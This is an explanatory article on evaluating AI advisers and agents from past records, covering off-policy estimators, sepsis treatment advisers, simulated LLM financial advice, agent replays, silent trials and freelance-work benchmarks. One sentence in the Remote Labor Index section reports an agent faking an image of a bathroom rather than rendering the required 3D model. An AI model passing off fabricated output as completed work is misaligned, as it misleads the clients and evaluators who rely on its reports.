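In the United States, judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, based largely on what they expect each person to do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an algorithm could make these decisions better. The records show which released defendants went on to commit a crime, but they can't show whether the algorithm would have been right to recommend releasing someone the judge jailed.

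Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (the "label") exists only for people whom an earlier decision selected. Banks have the same problem, since they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid a loan. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes it as a general difficulty, because the data come from the same decision process that the AI is supposed to improve.

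Jailed defendants might not have behaved like released ones with similar files, because the judge may have noticed something in court that isn't in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them commit a crime. A strict judge releases 80 of 100, and 15 of them do. An evaluator has the algorithm choose ten more people to jail from the lenient judge's 90. If six of those ten had committed a crime, the algorithm has released 80 people, as many as the strict judge, with 12 offenders instead of 15. The evaluator didn't have to guess any outcomes. But this method can't test an algorithm that would release people whom the lenient judge jailed.

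In one of the study's simulations, the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. These figures are less certain than the comparison above because the algorithm would have released some people whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate what those people would have done. Judges may also care about more than total crime, so the researchers checked other outcomes. They found that violent crime would have fallen too, and that the algorithm could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

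Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, later found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. This suggests that what judges notice in court seldom makes up for their mistakes.

### Reweighting the records

Off-policy evaluation uses records of decisions made one way to estimate how another way would have done. A policy here means a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, so doctors' habits are a policy and so is an AI adviser. The simplest method is inverse propensity weighting, which Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, write essentially as:

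V = (1/n) · Σ [ new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / old(aᵢ | xᵢ) ] · Yᵢ

Here xᵢ is the recorded information about patient i, aᵢ is the treatment the patient received and Yᵢ is the outcome. The fraction is the patient's weight, which is the chance that the new policy would have chosen that treatment divided by the chance that the old policy would have.

Suppose a clinic has records of 200 patients, half with a mild illness and half with a severe one. The doctors gave a drug to 20 of the mild patients and 80 of the severe ones. An AI adviser would give the drug to everyone, so we can score its advice using only the 100 patients who took the drug.

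| Illness | Took the drug | Recovered | Weight per patient | Recoveries after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 20 of 100 | 18 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 90 |
| Severe | 80 of 100 | 48 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 60 |
| **Total** | 100 of 200 | 66 | | **150 of 200** |

Each mild patient who took the drug counts as five, because the doctors gave it to only one in five mild patients. The estimated recovery rate under the AI's policy is 75%.

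Suppose that, among the patients who didn't take the drug, 72 of the 80 mild cases and six of the 20 severe cases recovered. The recovery rate under the doctors' own choices was then 72%, so following the AI would seem to add three percentage points. Without weighting, the drug would have looked harmful, since 66% of those who took it recovered, compared with 78% of those who didn't. That difference arises only because the doctors mostly gave the drug to the sicker patients.

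### When the adviser recommends something rare

Now suppose the doctors had given the drug to only one of the 100 mild patients. That patient would have a weight of 100, so the estimated recovery rate would be 80% if they recovered and 30% if they didn't. If no mild patient had taken the drug, we couldn't estimate the rate from the records. An adviser that mostly agrees with doctors is therefore the easiest to evaluate, but it also has the least room to improve on their decisions.

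The problem grows quickly when treatment involves a series of decisions, because the weights multiply. If the new policy is twice as likely as the doctors to choose each treatment that a patient received, the weight on that patient's outcome after ten decisions is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Researchers measure the damage with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted patients who would provide as much information:

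effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others each have a weight of 1, the 100 patients provide about as much information as four equally weighted patients. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, 44,894 patients had an effective sample size of 93.6, and the largest weight was about 980 trillion.

Evaluators often cap the weights or divide them by their total. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) explains that these adjustments make the estimate less variable but introduce some bias. The adjustments can't add information about treatments that doctors seldom tried.

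### The doubly robust estimator

Another approach is to fit a model that predicts each patient's outcome under any treatment, then average its predictions for the treatments the adviser would choose. This works even for rare treatments, but the model may be wrong. The doubly robust estimator starts with those predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V = (1/n) · Σ [ q(xᵢ, new) + wᵢ · (Yᵢ − q(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

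Here q(xᵢ, new) is the predicted outcome under the new policy, q(xᵢ, aᵢ) is the prediction for the treatment the patient received, and wᵢ is the same weight as before.

In the clinic, suppose the model predicts that 80% of mild patients would recover with the drug. That would mean 16 recoveries among the 20 who took it, but 18 recovered. Each of the two extra recoveries has a weight of 5, so together they add ten recoveries per 100 mild patients and raise the estimate to 90%. If the model predicts 65% for severe patients, the same correction lowers the estimate to 60%. The overall estimate is again 75%, whereas the model alone would have given 72.5%.

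The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the model or the doctors' treatment probabilities are right. If the model is right, its errors average out to zero, so the weights don't matter much. If the probabilities are right, the correction removes the model's errors on average. But when few patients received what the adviser recommends, the correction is very noisy, and limiting the weights to reduce the noise makes the estimate depend mostly on the model.

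### What doctors saw and the records didn't

None of these methods works if doctors chose treatments for reasons that affect the outcome but don't appear in the records. Statisticians call this hidden confounding.

Suppose the doctors withheld the drug from 20 severely ill patients because they looked too frail to tolerate it, and nobody wrote that down. Suppose also that the drug does nothing. Of the 80 sturdier patients, 60% recover with or without it, and of the 20 frail ones, 30% do. Giving everyone the drug would then produce a recovery rate of 72%, the same as the doctors achieved. The estimated gain of three points came entirely from the difference in frailty between treated and untreated patients, and collecting data on more patients would make the estimate more precise without removing that error.

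### The AI Clinician

Sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail, has become the main test case for these methods. Doctors must repeatedly decide how much fluid to give and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. They often disagree about both, so the records contain varied treatments to compare.

The best-known sepsis adviser is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). It recommended doses for each four-hour period. The researchers built 500 versions from the records of one US hospital, chose the best by off-policy evaluation and tested it on 79,073 admissions to other hospitals. On a scale from −100 for death to +100 for survival, the AI's policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors'. Patients whose doses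 came closest to its recommendations had the lowest death rate.

Testing at other hospitals helps show that the chosen version wasn't just lucky, but it doesn't remove confounding if doctors everywhere treat the sickest patients differently. For example, a patient close to death may receive a dose of vasopressors far above the recommended one and die of the illness rather than the difference in dose.

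*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, 2019) questioned whether the system had learned the best treatments. Komorowski and colleagues (2019) responded with more detail about their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

One reason for doubt is that when the AI's vasopressor dose matched the doctors', both doses were nearly always zero. In the original figures, fewer than a third of the patients in the test data received vasopressors at all. Patients were on them 17% of the time and the AI would have given them 30% of the time, so both doses were zero at least 53% of the time. The doses matched 58% of the time overall. This agreement is weak evidence that the AI chose good doses when it did recommend the drugs.

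Before the AI Clinician was published, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) tried four weighting methods on sepsis records, including two doubly robust ones, and concluded that all four were unreliable for this problem.

### A language model that treats sepsis

Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, applied a doubly robust estimator to a system built on a language model. It makes a recommendation every four hours:

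1. **Propose.** A small language model, trained to imitate doctors, reads the patient's measurements. It gives a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.
2. **Draw.** The system draws eight suggestions at random using those probabilities.
3. **Select.** A separate model, trained on which patients survived, picks the suggestion with the best predicted outcome. It avoids suggestions on which its two internal estimates disagree widely, if it can.

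The researchers can calculate the exact probability of every recommendation. For example, if the language model gives the highest-ranked combination a 10% probability, the chance that the combination appears at least once in eight draws is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. Off-policy evaluation requires these probabilities, which a chatbot's written answer doesn't provide.

The system was tested on 500 patients whose records had not been used to train it. Survival scored +1 and death −1, with a small discount for each four-hour step before the outcome.

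| Policy | Estimated value | 95% interval | Gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 0.667 | 0.644 to 0.691 | | |
| Full system | 0.881 | 0.762 to 0.968 | +0.214 | 0.091 to 0.300 |
| Language model without tuning | 0.181 | −0.281 to 1.013 | −0.485 | −0.950 to 0.341 |
| Random doses | −1.498 | −1.996 to 0.838 | −2.165 | −2.664 to 0.170 |

The interval for the untuned model's value runs from terrible scores to scores above 1, which no policy can achieve. The estimate for random doses is also impossible, because it is below −1. The full system's result looks much more convincing, because the whole interval for its gain is above zero.

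Moving one patient from death to survival adds about 2 to the total score, so a gain of 0.214 would mean roughly 10.7 fewer deaths per 100 patients, when only 15.2 per 100 died. Preventing about 70% of sepsis deaths would be one of the greatest advances ever made in intensive care, and a retrospective estimate isn't nearly enough evidence for that. Pei and colleagues warn against reading their values as changes in mortality.

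The effective sample size was 1.9 patients out of 500 for the full system and 2.1 for the untuned model, so the full system's narrower interval doesn't come from having more relevant patients. The researchers also capped 47% of the full system's decision-by-decision weights. The full system's estimate therefore depends heavily on the model that predicts outcomes, and the interval leaves out the uncertainty from training that model. Using the outcome model alone also gives a gain, of about 0.12, but this is not independent evidence because the doubly robust estimate uses the same predictions.

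At a hospital in Beijing, the researchers kept every policy close enough to the doctors' choices to avoid extreme weights. The evidence for the system was weaker in this more reliable comparison, with an estimated gain of 0.058 and an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. This doesn't show that the system is useless, because keeping it close to the doctors' choices would shrink a real gain as well as a false one.

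The language model doesn't seem to have caused the gain either. When the researchers replaced it with a small numerical model that also imitated doctors, the estimated value was 0.880.

### What such an estimate is good for

An estimate from old records can help researchers decide which policies deserve a randomised trial. It can also reveal recommendations that differ so much from normal practice that nobody can tell from the records whether they are safe. But without a trial, it can't establish that the system would save lives, because nobody can check the records for reasons that doctors didn't write down.

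A good average can also hide worse results in the cases where advice matters most. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated another sepsis adviser on 6,928 patients. The adviser's estimated value was 2.97 points higher than the doctors' on the paper's scale, with an interval from 1.22 to 4.61. In cases where the reasonable treatments varied widely, its estimated value was 1.43 points lower than the doctors', although that difference could be chance. Doctors presumably need less help with the straightforward cases, in which the adviser did better.

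The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 physicians and had a panel of experts rate every possible treatment. Physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation chose one of the best treatments 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed it, they would have done so only 31.8% of the time. When the recommendation was poor, many chose a similar but better dose, perhaps because the advice made them reconsider the case. Physicians without advice chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time, and the difference from 56.3% wasn't statistically significant. An off-policy estimate of the AI's own choices would miss this effect because it is calculated as if doctors did exactly what the AI recommends.

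These methods also work on chatbot conversations, but they need enough users. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) estimated how well a health coach would do if it always used a tool such as web search. That policy scored highest overall of the four compared, but it seemed to make things worse for people who knew little about health and were confident in their own abilities. The study had only seven users, so one person could have produced that result. The scores reflected satisfaction and whether the tools worked, not users' health.

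Developers can make future records much more informative by having the adviser choose at random among options that experts consider equally reasonable, and having the software save the probability of each. An evaluator then knows exactly why each person got one recommendation rather than another. The choice of probabilities matters too. When Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items to recommend, 1,000 records that concentrated on promising items were as informative as 100,000 that covered all items equally.

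### Simulating a lifetime of advice

No set of records can show what happens to people who follow a chatbot's financial advice for 40 years, because chatbots haven't existed for that long. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, simulated it instead. They asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances to an AI and request advice on spending and investing, and used the prompts of 952 of them. They then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22, repeating five steps every year:

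1. **Describe the person.** In the paper's example, a 22-year-old earns $29,480 and has no savings.
2. **Choose a prompt.** The software picks one at random from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures with the simulated person's own. The example uses a prompt from a 23-year-old who earned $30,000 and wanted "slow gain".
3. **Get the advice.** GPT-5.2 answers in up to 200 words. Here it suggests an emergency fund, then a broad stock fund.
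4. **Turn it into amounts.** A smaller model converts the answer into $22,847 of spending, $1,000 of safe savings and $5,633 in stock funds.
5. **Draw the year's luck.** The simulation randomly determines pay, job losses and investment returns. In the example, the person starts the next year with $7,267 in savings and an income of $36,528.

A simulation can give two people the same luck and change only the advice, so it shows what would have happened under different advice, which real records cannot. The researchers used a simulation to compare prompts from different groups. Prompts by women led to 4.1% less wealth at 60 than prompts by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended holding less in stocks. To find out why, they added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to prompts that didn't mention gender. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock holdings came from what women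 and men wrote, and a third from how the model responded to the stated gender.

### Two benchmarks for the advice

Following the advice would change many people's finances considerably. A third of the survey respondents owned no stocks, but more than 99% of the simulated people did at some point. On average, the simulated people held about 65% of their savings in stocks and had more than $1 million by age 65.

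To judge whether the advice was sensible, Choukhmane and colleagues compared it with two benchmarks. One is an economic model that calculates the best plan for someone with given attitudes to risk and to spending now rather than later. The other is GPT-5.2's own advice in response to an "academic" prompt, which describes the person's finances in full, states what to assume about the economy and asks for professional advice.

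| | Ordinary prompts | Academic prompt | Economic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | 30.7% | 14.6% | No preference for round numbers |
| Spending after losing a job | Falls by about half | Falls less and recovers faster | Barely falls |
| Response when market movements change the mix of investments | Leaves it | Leaves it | Restores the intended mix |

The academic prompt shows that some of the weaknesses come from what people ask, so a model that asked better questions might give better advice. But the academic prompt made no difference to rebalancing.

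Following the advice also seems to mean saving too much. The researchers calculated how patient someone would have to be for the ordinary advice to suit them, and got a yearly discount factor of 1.044. That means valuing next year's spending 4.4% more than this year's, which hardly anyone does. With the academic prompt, the factor fell to 0.99, and a factor below 1 means preferring to spend now rather than later.

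### How much depends on the assumed economy

The simulation assumes that safe savings earn 2% a year after inflation and that stocks earn 6.4 percentage points more on average, with a volatility of 20%. The stock figures come from US history, mostly the 20th century, when American investors did very well. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose someone saves $5,000 a year for 43 years and keeps 65% of it in stocks. Ignoring tax and volatility, they would retire with:

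| Average yearly return of stocks above safe savings | Savings at retirement | Gain over holding only safe savings |
|---|---|---|
| 6.4 points | $980,000 | $644,000 |
| 3 points | $543,000 | $207,000 |
| None | $336,000 | $0 |

Halving the assumed advantage of stocks removes about two-thirds of the gain from this part of the advice. Running more simulated lifetimes with the same assumptions wouldn't reveal how much the gain depends on that advantage.

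The simulation also treats stock returns and job losses as unrelated. In a recession, someone may lose their job just after their savings have shrunk, and have to sell stocks at a low price to pay the rent. Holding 65% in stocks is therefore probably riskier than it is in the simulation, especially for people whose jobs depend on the economy.

Other assumptions affect which advice can do well. The researchers set the returns on individual stocks and cryptocurrency so that adding them couldn't improve the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio of safe savings and a broad stock fund. That is sensible for most savers, but it means the simulation can't test whether GPT-5.2 is good at picking stocks.

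Gemini 3 Flash gave similar results to GPT-5.2, but it was tested in the same simulated economy, so the similarity doesn't support the simulation's assumptions. A better check would run the advice through several economies, including one where stocks do badly for decades and one where crashes and layoffs coincide. Advice to build an emergency fund would probably be useful in all of them, while the value of advice to put most of one's savings in stocks could vary a lot.

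## Which finance methods carry over to AI agents and other advice

Shares have public prices whether or not anyone follows the advice to buy them. Most of finance's methods for testing advice depend on this, so evaluators in other fields need to check what each method assumes before borrowing it. The last column of the table covers software agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks themselves by clicking, typing, sending messages or running programs.

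| Finance method | What it assumes | Medical, business and personal advice | Software agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated inputs | Records show what people knew on each date | Mostly true in clinics and firms, rarely in households | True, because logs carry exact times |
| Matched baselines | Similar cases exist with known results | True for common illnesses and routine business decisions, less so for personal ones | True, because a person or another agent can do the same task |
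| Correction for many tries | The developer counted every version tested | True if the developer kept the count | The same, though automated tuning can produce thousands of versions |
| Paper trading | Acting on the advice wouldn't change the outcome | True for forecasts, false for most other advice | False once the agent acts differently from the person in the records |
| Cost deduction | The costs have a price | True in business, but side effects and effort need estimates | True for fees and computing, but evaluators must add the time people spend checking |
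| Scoring every alternative from prices | Each option has a known result | False, apart from a few cases such as rejected quotes | True only if the evaluator can restart the task and try another option |
| Risk adjustment | Results share a unit, and a market return exists for comparison | False, so report the spread of results and the worst ones | False, so report how often the agent fails badly |

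### No common unit

An evaluator can convert different outcomes into a single score, but the score depends on the conversion rate. Reporting the rate at which the advice breaks even is often more useful. Suppose people who follow a chatbot's advice to prepare their own tax returns save $240 in fees and spend eight extra hours. The advice suits anyone who values an hour of their time at less than $30.

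A break-even rate also works for outcomes that aren't measured in money. If a drug prevents 20 days of pain a year and causes 5 days of nausea, it is worth taking for anyone who thinks a day of pain is more than a quarter as bad as a day of nausea. With more than two kinds of outcome there is no single break-even rate, so the evaluator should ask people how much each outcome matters to them before anyone knows the results.

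### No price for the path not taken

Some decisions leave a partial record of the alternative. A firm that collects three quotes knows what the two rejected suppliers would have charged, and someone who turns down a job knows the salary. But the firm doesn't know whether a rejected supplier would have delivered on time, and the person doesn't know whether they would have liked the job. Scoring the alternative by its price alone therefore favours advisers that recommend cheap but unreliable options.

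A business can sometimes estimate how it would have done without the advice by following it in only half its branches. For one-off personal decisions, the evaluator usually has to rely on other people's results.

### Outcomes that are years away

An evaluator can measure an early result that is known to affect a later one, as Baldinger did by measuring diversification instead of returns. The estimate of the later result then depends on whether the early change lasts. Suppose advice leads people to save an extra $50 a month, and savings earn 3% a year after inflation. After 30 years, someone who kept this up would have about $28,500 more, while someone who stopped after five years and left the money invested would have about $6,700 more. A one-year test can't show which will happen, so its report should give both figures.

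### When an agent leaves the log

Agents that act over many steps create another problem for replays. Suppose an email log shows a buyer asking a supplier for the price of 500 hinges and getting an answer. In a replay, the agent instead asks whether the supplier has a cheaper equivalent. Nobody asked this in the original exchange, so the log contains no reply, and the replay can't show what the agent would have done after reading one. As *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science* (2026) explains, an agent's clicks and edits change what it can observe later.

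Even an agent that closely imitates people soon diverges from their recorded actions. If it has a 90% chance of choosing the recorded action at each step, it has a 35% chance of matching all of the first ten steps and a 12% chance of matching all of the first 20.

Many evaluators avoid the problem by returning the agent to the recorded path after every step and counting how many of its actions match. This penalises agents that take a different route to the same goal, and it doesn't show how agents handle their own mistakes. *UItron* (2025) found that the same agents consistently scored higher live than in replays, probably because they could explore and recover from errors.

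Better replays reduce these errors. *ElderBench* (2026) records several people doing each task and merges their paths into a map, so an agent can succeed by any route on it. *UI-S1* (2025) lets the agent keep its own earlier steps as its history, instead of replacing them with the recorded person's. Scores from this method explained 93% of the variation in success on a live test, against 47% for an ordinary replay. *Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) tested six models that operate phones and also found that replay scores tracked live success more closely when the agent kept its own history. It still treats these scores as an approximation, not a substitute for live tests. Neither kind of replay can show the agent a screen that nobody recorded.

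### Resettable test environments

The most direct solution is to let each agent act in a working environment, then reset the environment for the next one. AndroidWorld does this with phone apps. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) reports restoring the apps and returning to the home screen before each attempt. The researchers gave every agent the same 116 goals and recorded its success, number of steps, running time and model usage.

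Testing an agent on a phone is better in one respect than replaying the stock market, because the phone responds to what the agent does. Wang's trading replay had to estimate how an order would move the price, whereas a test phone shows the actual next screen.

However, someone has to build the environment, and it may leave out what makes the real task hard. A developer can restore a calendar app in seconds but can't make a supplier forget yesterday's negotiation. An agent might do well with a simulated supplier that always replies promptly but badly with real ones.

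### Running the agent silently beside a person

The closest equivalent to paper trading is a silent trial, in which the AI system works on live cases but decision-makers don't see its output. *STEP* (2026), which introduces software for such trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has received less attention than developing models or testing them in formal clinical studies.

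*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why it is useful. The researchers' model examined ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicted which ones would need surgery. They measured its accuracy as the chance that it rated a randomly chosen kidney that needed surgery as riskier than one that didn't. This was 90% on held-back images from the original data, but 50% on 523 kidneys in a silent trial, no better than guessing. In that trial, the model flagged every kidney as needing surgery.

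The new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for which kidney was affected barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new ones as JPEGs raised accuracy to 85%. After retraining, the model reached 91% in a second silent trial. Without the first trial, the hospital might have discovered the fault only after doctors started using the model.

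A silent trial can also test written advice. In *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024), five nurses and five junior doctors made decisions about patients awaiting surgery as usual, and only then asked the chatbot. They recorded whether its answer agreed with what they had decided with a senior doctor. This order prevents the chatbot from influencing the decision, but the trial measures agreement rather than the value of the advice. If the chatbot disagrees, nobody finds out how the patient would have fared under its advice. Kwong's study has a similar limitation because it counted a kidney as needing surgery if surgeons operated on it.

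Running a tool silently is more informative when combined with a comparison group. At Penda Health, AI Consult also ran for the clinicians who didn't have access to it, in what *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* calls shadow mode, and logged the warnings they would have received. An evaluator can then compare visits in which clinicians received a warning with visits in which they would have received one, and leave out the many visits without a warning.

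For an agent with a long task, silent running has the same problem as a log, because the agent can suggest a next step but the person's action determines what happens next. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) recommends silent running to check speed, missing data and disagreements with clinicians, but warns that good results from it aren't enough to justify going live.

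### Learned simulators

If nobody can reset the real environment, researchers can train a model to imitate it. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, train one called ADWM on logs from older agents. It works as follows:

1. The new agent reads the situation and chooses an action.
2. ADWM starts with random numbers and gradually refines them into a numerical summary of what the environment would show next. It takes into account the action and what this agent would be likely to do afterwards.
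3. The agent reads that summary, in a form converted for it, and acts again.
4. When the simulated task ends, ADWM adds up the predicted rewards. The average over many simulated tasks is the agent's estimated value.

ADWM refines the whole summary at once, so an early wrong word can't distort the rest of the reply, as it can when a language model writes word by word. Errors can still build up from one step to the next.

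Liu and colleagues tested ADWM on four kinds of task: answering questions, running science experiments, doing household chores in a text game and shopping on a simulated website. They made five versions of each agent by replacing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of its actions with random ones. They ran every version in the real test environment and checked whether ADWM had ranked them correctly. The table gives the rank correlation with the real results across six comparisons.

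| Method | Average | Worst comparison |
|---|---|---|
| ADWM | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted-Q evaluation | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

Importance sampling, the reweighting method used on clinic records, failed here because its weights spanned up to 30 orders of magnitude. The weighted version, which divides by the total weight, matched or beat ADWM in three comparisons. Liu and colleagues attribute those results to ties created when the computer rounded very small numbers.

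ADWM's results are promising, but the test was fairly easy. An agent that acts randomly half the time is usually much worse than one that never does, whereas a developer may need to choose between two good agents. Five of the six comparisons ranked only five versions each, and the 95% interval for one of them ran from −0.91 to 1. The test also measured rankings rather than the accuracy of the estimated values, so developers can't yet use ADWM to judge whether an agent is worth its cost.

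### Correcting cheap grades with a few true ones

A simulator supplies missing replies, but sometimes the evaluator has the replies and lacks the time to grade them. A language model can grade thousands cheaply, and people can grade a smaller sample to measure its errors. But people have often graded only an older model's replies, and the grading model may make different mistakes on a newer model's.

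Suppose a grader overrates long replies by 20 points and grades short ones correctly. Half of the old model's replies were long, so the grader overrated that model by 10 points on average. The new model writes long replies 90% of the time, so the grader overrates it by 18 points on average. If the new model's average grade is 80, its true score is 62, but subtracting the old model's error gives 70.

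Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, address this by giving more weight to human-graded replies that resemble the new model's:

V = average cheap grade of the new replies + Σ wᵢ · (true gradeᵢ − cheap gradeᵢ)

The weights wᵢ add up to 1. To choose them, OTROPE converts each reply into numbers that represent its meaning, then makes the weighted old replies match the new ones as closely as possible. In the example, the long replies would get 90% of the weight and the estimate would be 62. Unlike the doubly robust estimator, OTROPE doesn't require the probability of each model writing each reply, which commercial services often don't reveal.

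The researchers tried it on votes from Chatbot Arena, the earlier name of LMArena. They estimated how often people preferred a model's replies to its opponents'. The table gives the average error in percentage points:

| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| One large model grades alone | 15.3 | 22.8 |
| Small models, corrected by their average error | 8.6 | 7.5 |
| Small models, doubly robust correction | 8.8 | 6.5 |
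| Small models, OTROPE | 4.9 | 1.0 |

OTROPE still needed many human grades. With 800, its error for GPT-3.5 Turbo was 4.5 points. It also handles only single replies, and Xiang and colleagues leave longer conversations for later work.

The "true" grades in this test were people's preferences, so OTROPE estimated quality as people judged it. In principle, an evaluator could use real outcomes instead. A firm might have a model predict how 5,000 recommendations would turn out, then follow up 500 of them to correct the predictions.

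### A test based on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to real economic results than most tests of agents. It contains 240 freelance projects, such as floor plans, animations and data analysis, each with the client's instructions, the files needed and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Agents attempt the same projects, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

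The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 41.3% for the model of that name, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

The projects and prices are real, but the score is still a judgment of quality. No client received the agent's work, and nobody measured whether an advertisement made by an agent brought in customers. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that takes time to evaluate, such as improving a website's position in search results. This makes the test practical, but it removes projects that would naturally be measured by their results.

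The judges agreed with one another more than 94% of the time. They compared whole projects because work could meet every item on a detailed rubric and still look unprofessional. Replacing the judges with a model hasn't worked well. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an automated judge tuned on older models scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, while people scored them at 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and to catch this a judge had to open the crude 3D model the picture was supposed to show. The automated judge still ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

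The index also measures how much agents could reduce the total cost of the projects. It assumes that a professional does the project whenever the agent fails, but leaves out the cost of the failed attempt. Suppose an agent charges $50 to attempt a $200 project and succeeds 41% of the time. Trying the agent first saves an average of 0.41 × $200 − $50, or $32. Checking the work could easily cost more than that.

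Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that an agent could do a freelancer's whole job. A purchasing manager, for example, also has to notice when the firm is running out of hinges.

### Testing a purchasing adviser on 500 past orders

Suppose a firm is considering an AI adviser that recommends which supplier to use. The firm has records of 500 orders over 50 weeks, and its buyers collected several written quotes for each. The figures below are invented, but a real test could follow the same steps:

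1. **Freeze the data.** Copy each request, its quotes and the suppliers' records as they stood when the buyer decided. Keep cancelled orders and suppliers that have since closed. If possible, use a model whose training cutoff is before the first order, because even a model that has never seen the firm's records may remember a steel shortage.
2. **Write down the rules.** The main baseline is the buyer's actual choice, and the second is a simple rule of taking the cheapest quote from an approved supplier. The outcome is the total cost 90 days after the promised delivery date, including returns and a fixed charge for each day of delay.
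3. **Set aside the final test.** Use the oldest 100 orders to improve the prompt, then run the adviser once on the other 400. Testing only one version on those orders avoids the need for a correction like the deflated Sharpe ratio.
4. **Ask for one decision per order.** The adviser must pick a quote on file or state that it would do something else, such as negotiate. It can't leave the log partway through an order.
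5. **Score the decisions.** The adviser agrees with the buyer on 260 orders, so the difference is zero. On 110 it picks another quote, which shows the price. The firm estimates delays and returns from that supplier's other orders. On the remaining 30 it would do something else, so the evaluator assumes the buyer's order stands and reports these cases separately.
6. **Deduct the costs.** These include the adviser's fee, the buyers' time and the paperwork for using a different supplier.
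7. **Calculate an interval.** Draw 40 weeks at random from the 40 in the final test, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average. Do this thousands of times and report the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole weeks allows for events such as a port strike that affect many orders at once.

| | Total for 400 orders | Per order |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices on the 110 changed orders | +$19,800 | +$49.50 |
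| Estimated extra delays and returns | −$6,600 | −$16.50 |
| Paperwork for the changes | −$2,200 | −$5.50 |
| Adviser's fee | −$1,200 | −$3.00 |
| Buyers' time reading the advice | −$800 | −$2.00 |
| **Net value over the buyers' choices** | **+$9,000** | **+$22.50** |

Suppose the 95% interval runs from −$11 to +$56 per order. The adviser probably saves money, but the firm can't rule out a small loss. If the average and the variation stayed the same, the firm would need nearly 900 orders for the interval to exclude zero. The whole gain would also disappear if the adviser's ideas for the 30 unscored orders had lost an average of $300 each. If the cheapest-quote rule saved $18 per order, the adviser would save only $4.50 more per order than that free rule.

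The estimate for delays is the weakest figure in the table. Buyers may have avoided a cheap supplier on urgent orders for reasons they never wrote down, so its record on other orders could make the supplier look more reliable than it is. The firm could next run the adviser silently for three months, with buyers recording their choice and their reasons before they see its advice. After that, software could choose at random whenever a buyer would be happy with either supplier, which would let the firm start replacing estimated delays with observed ones.
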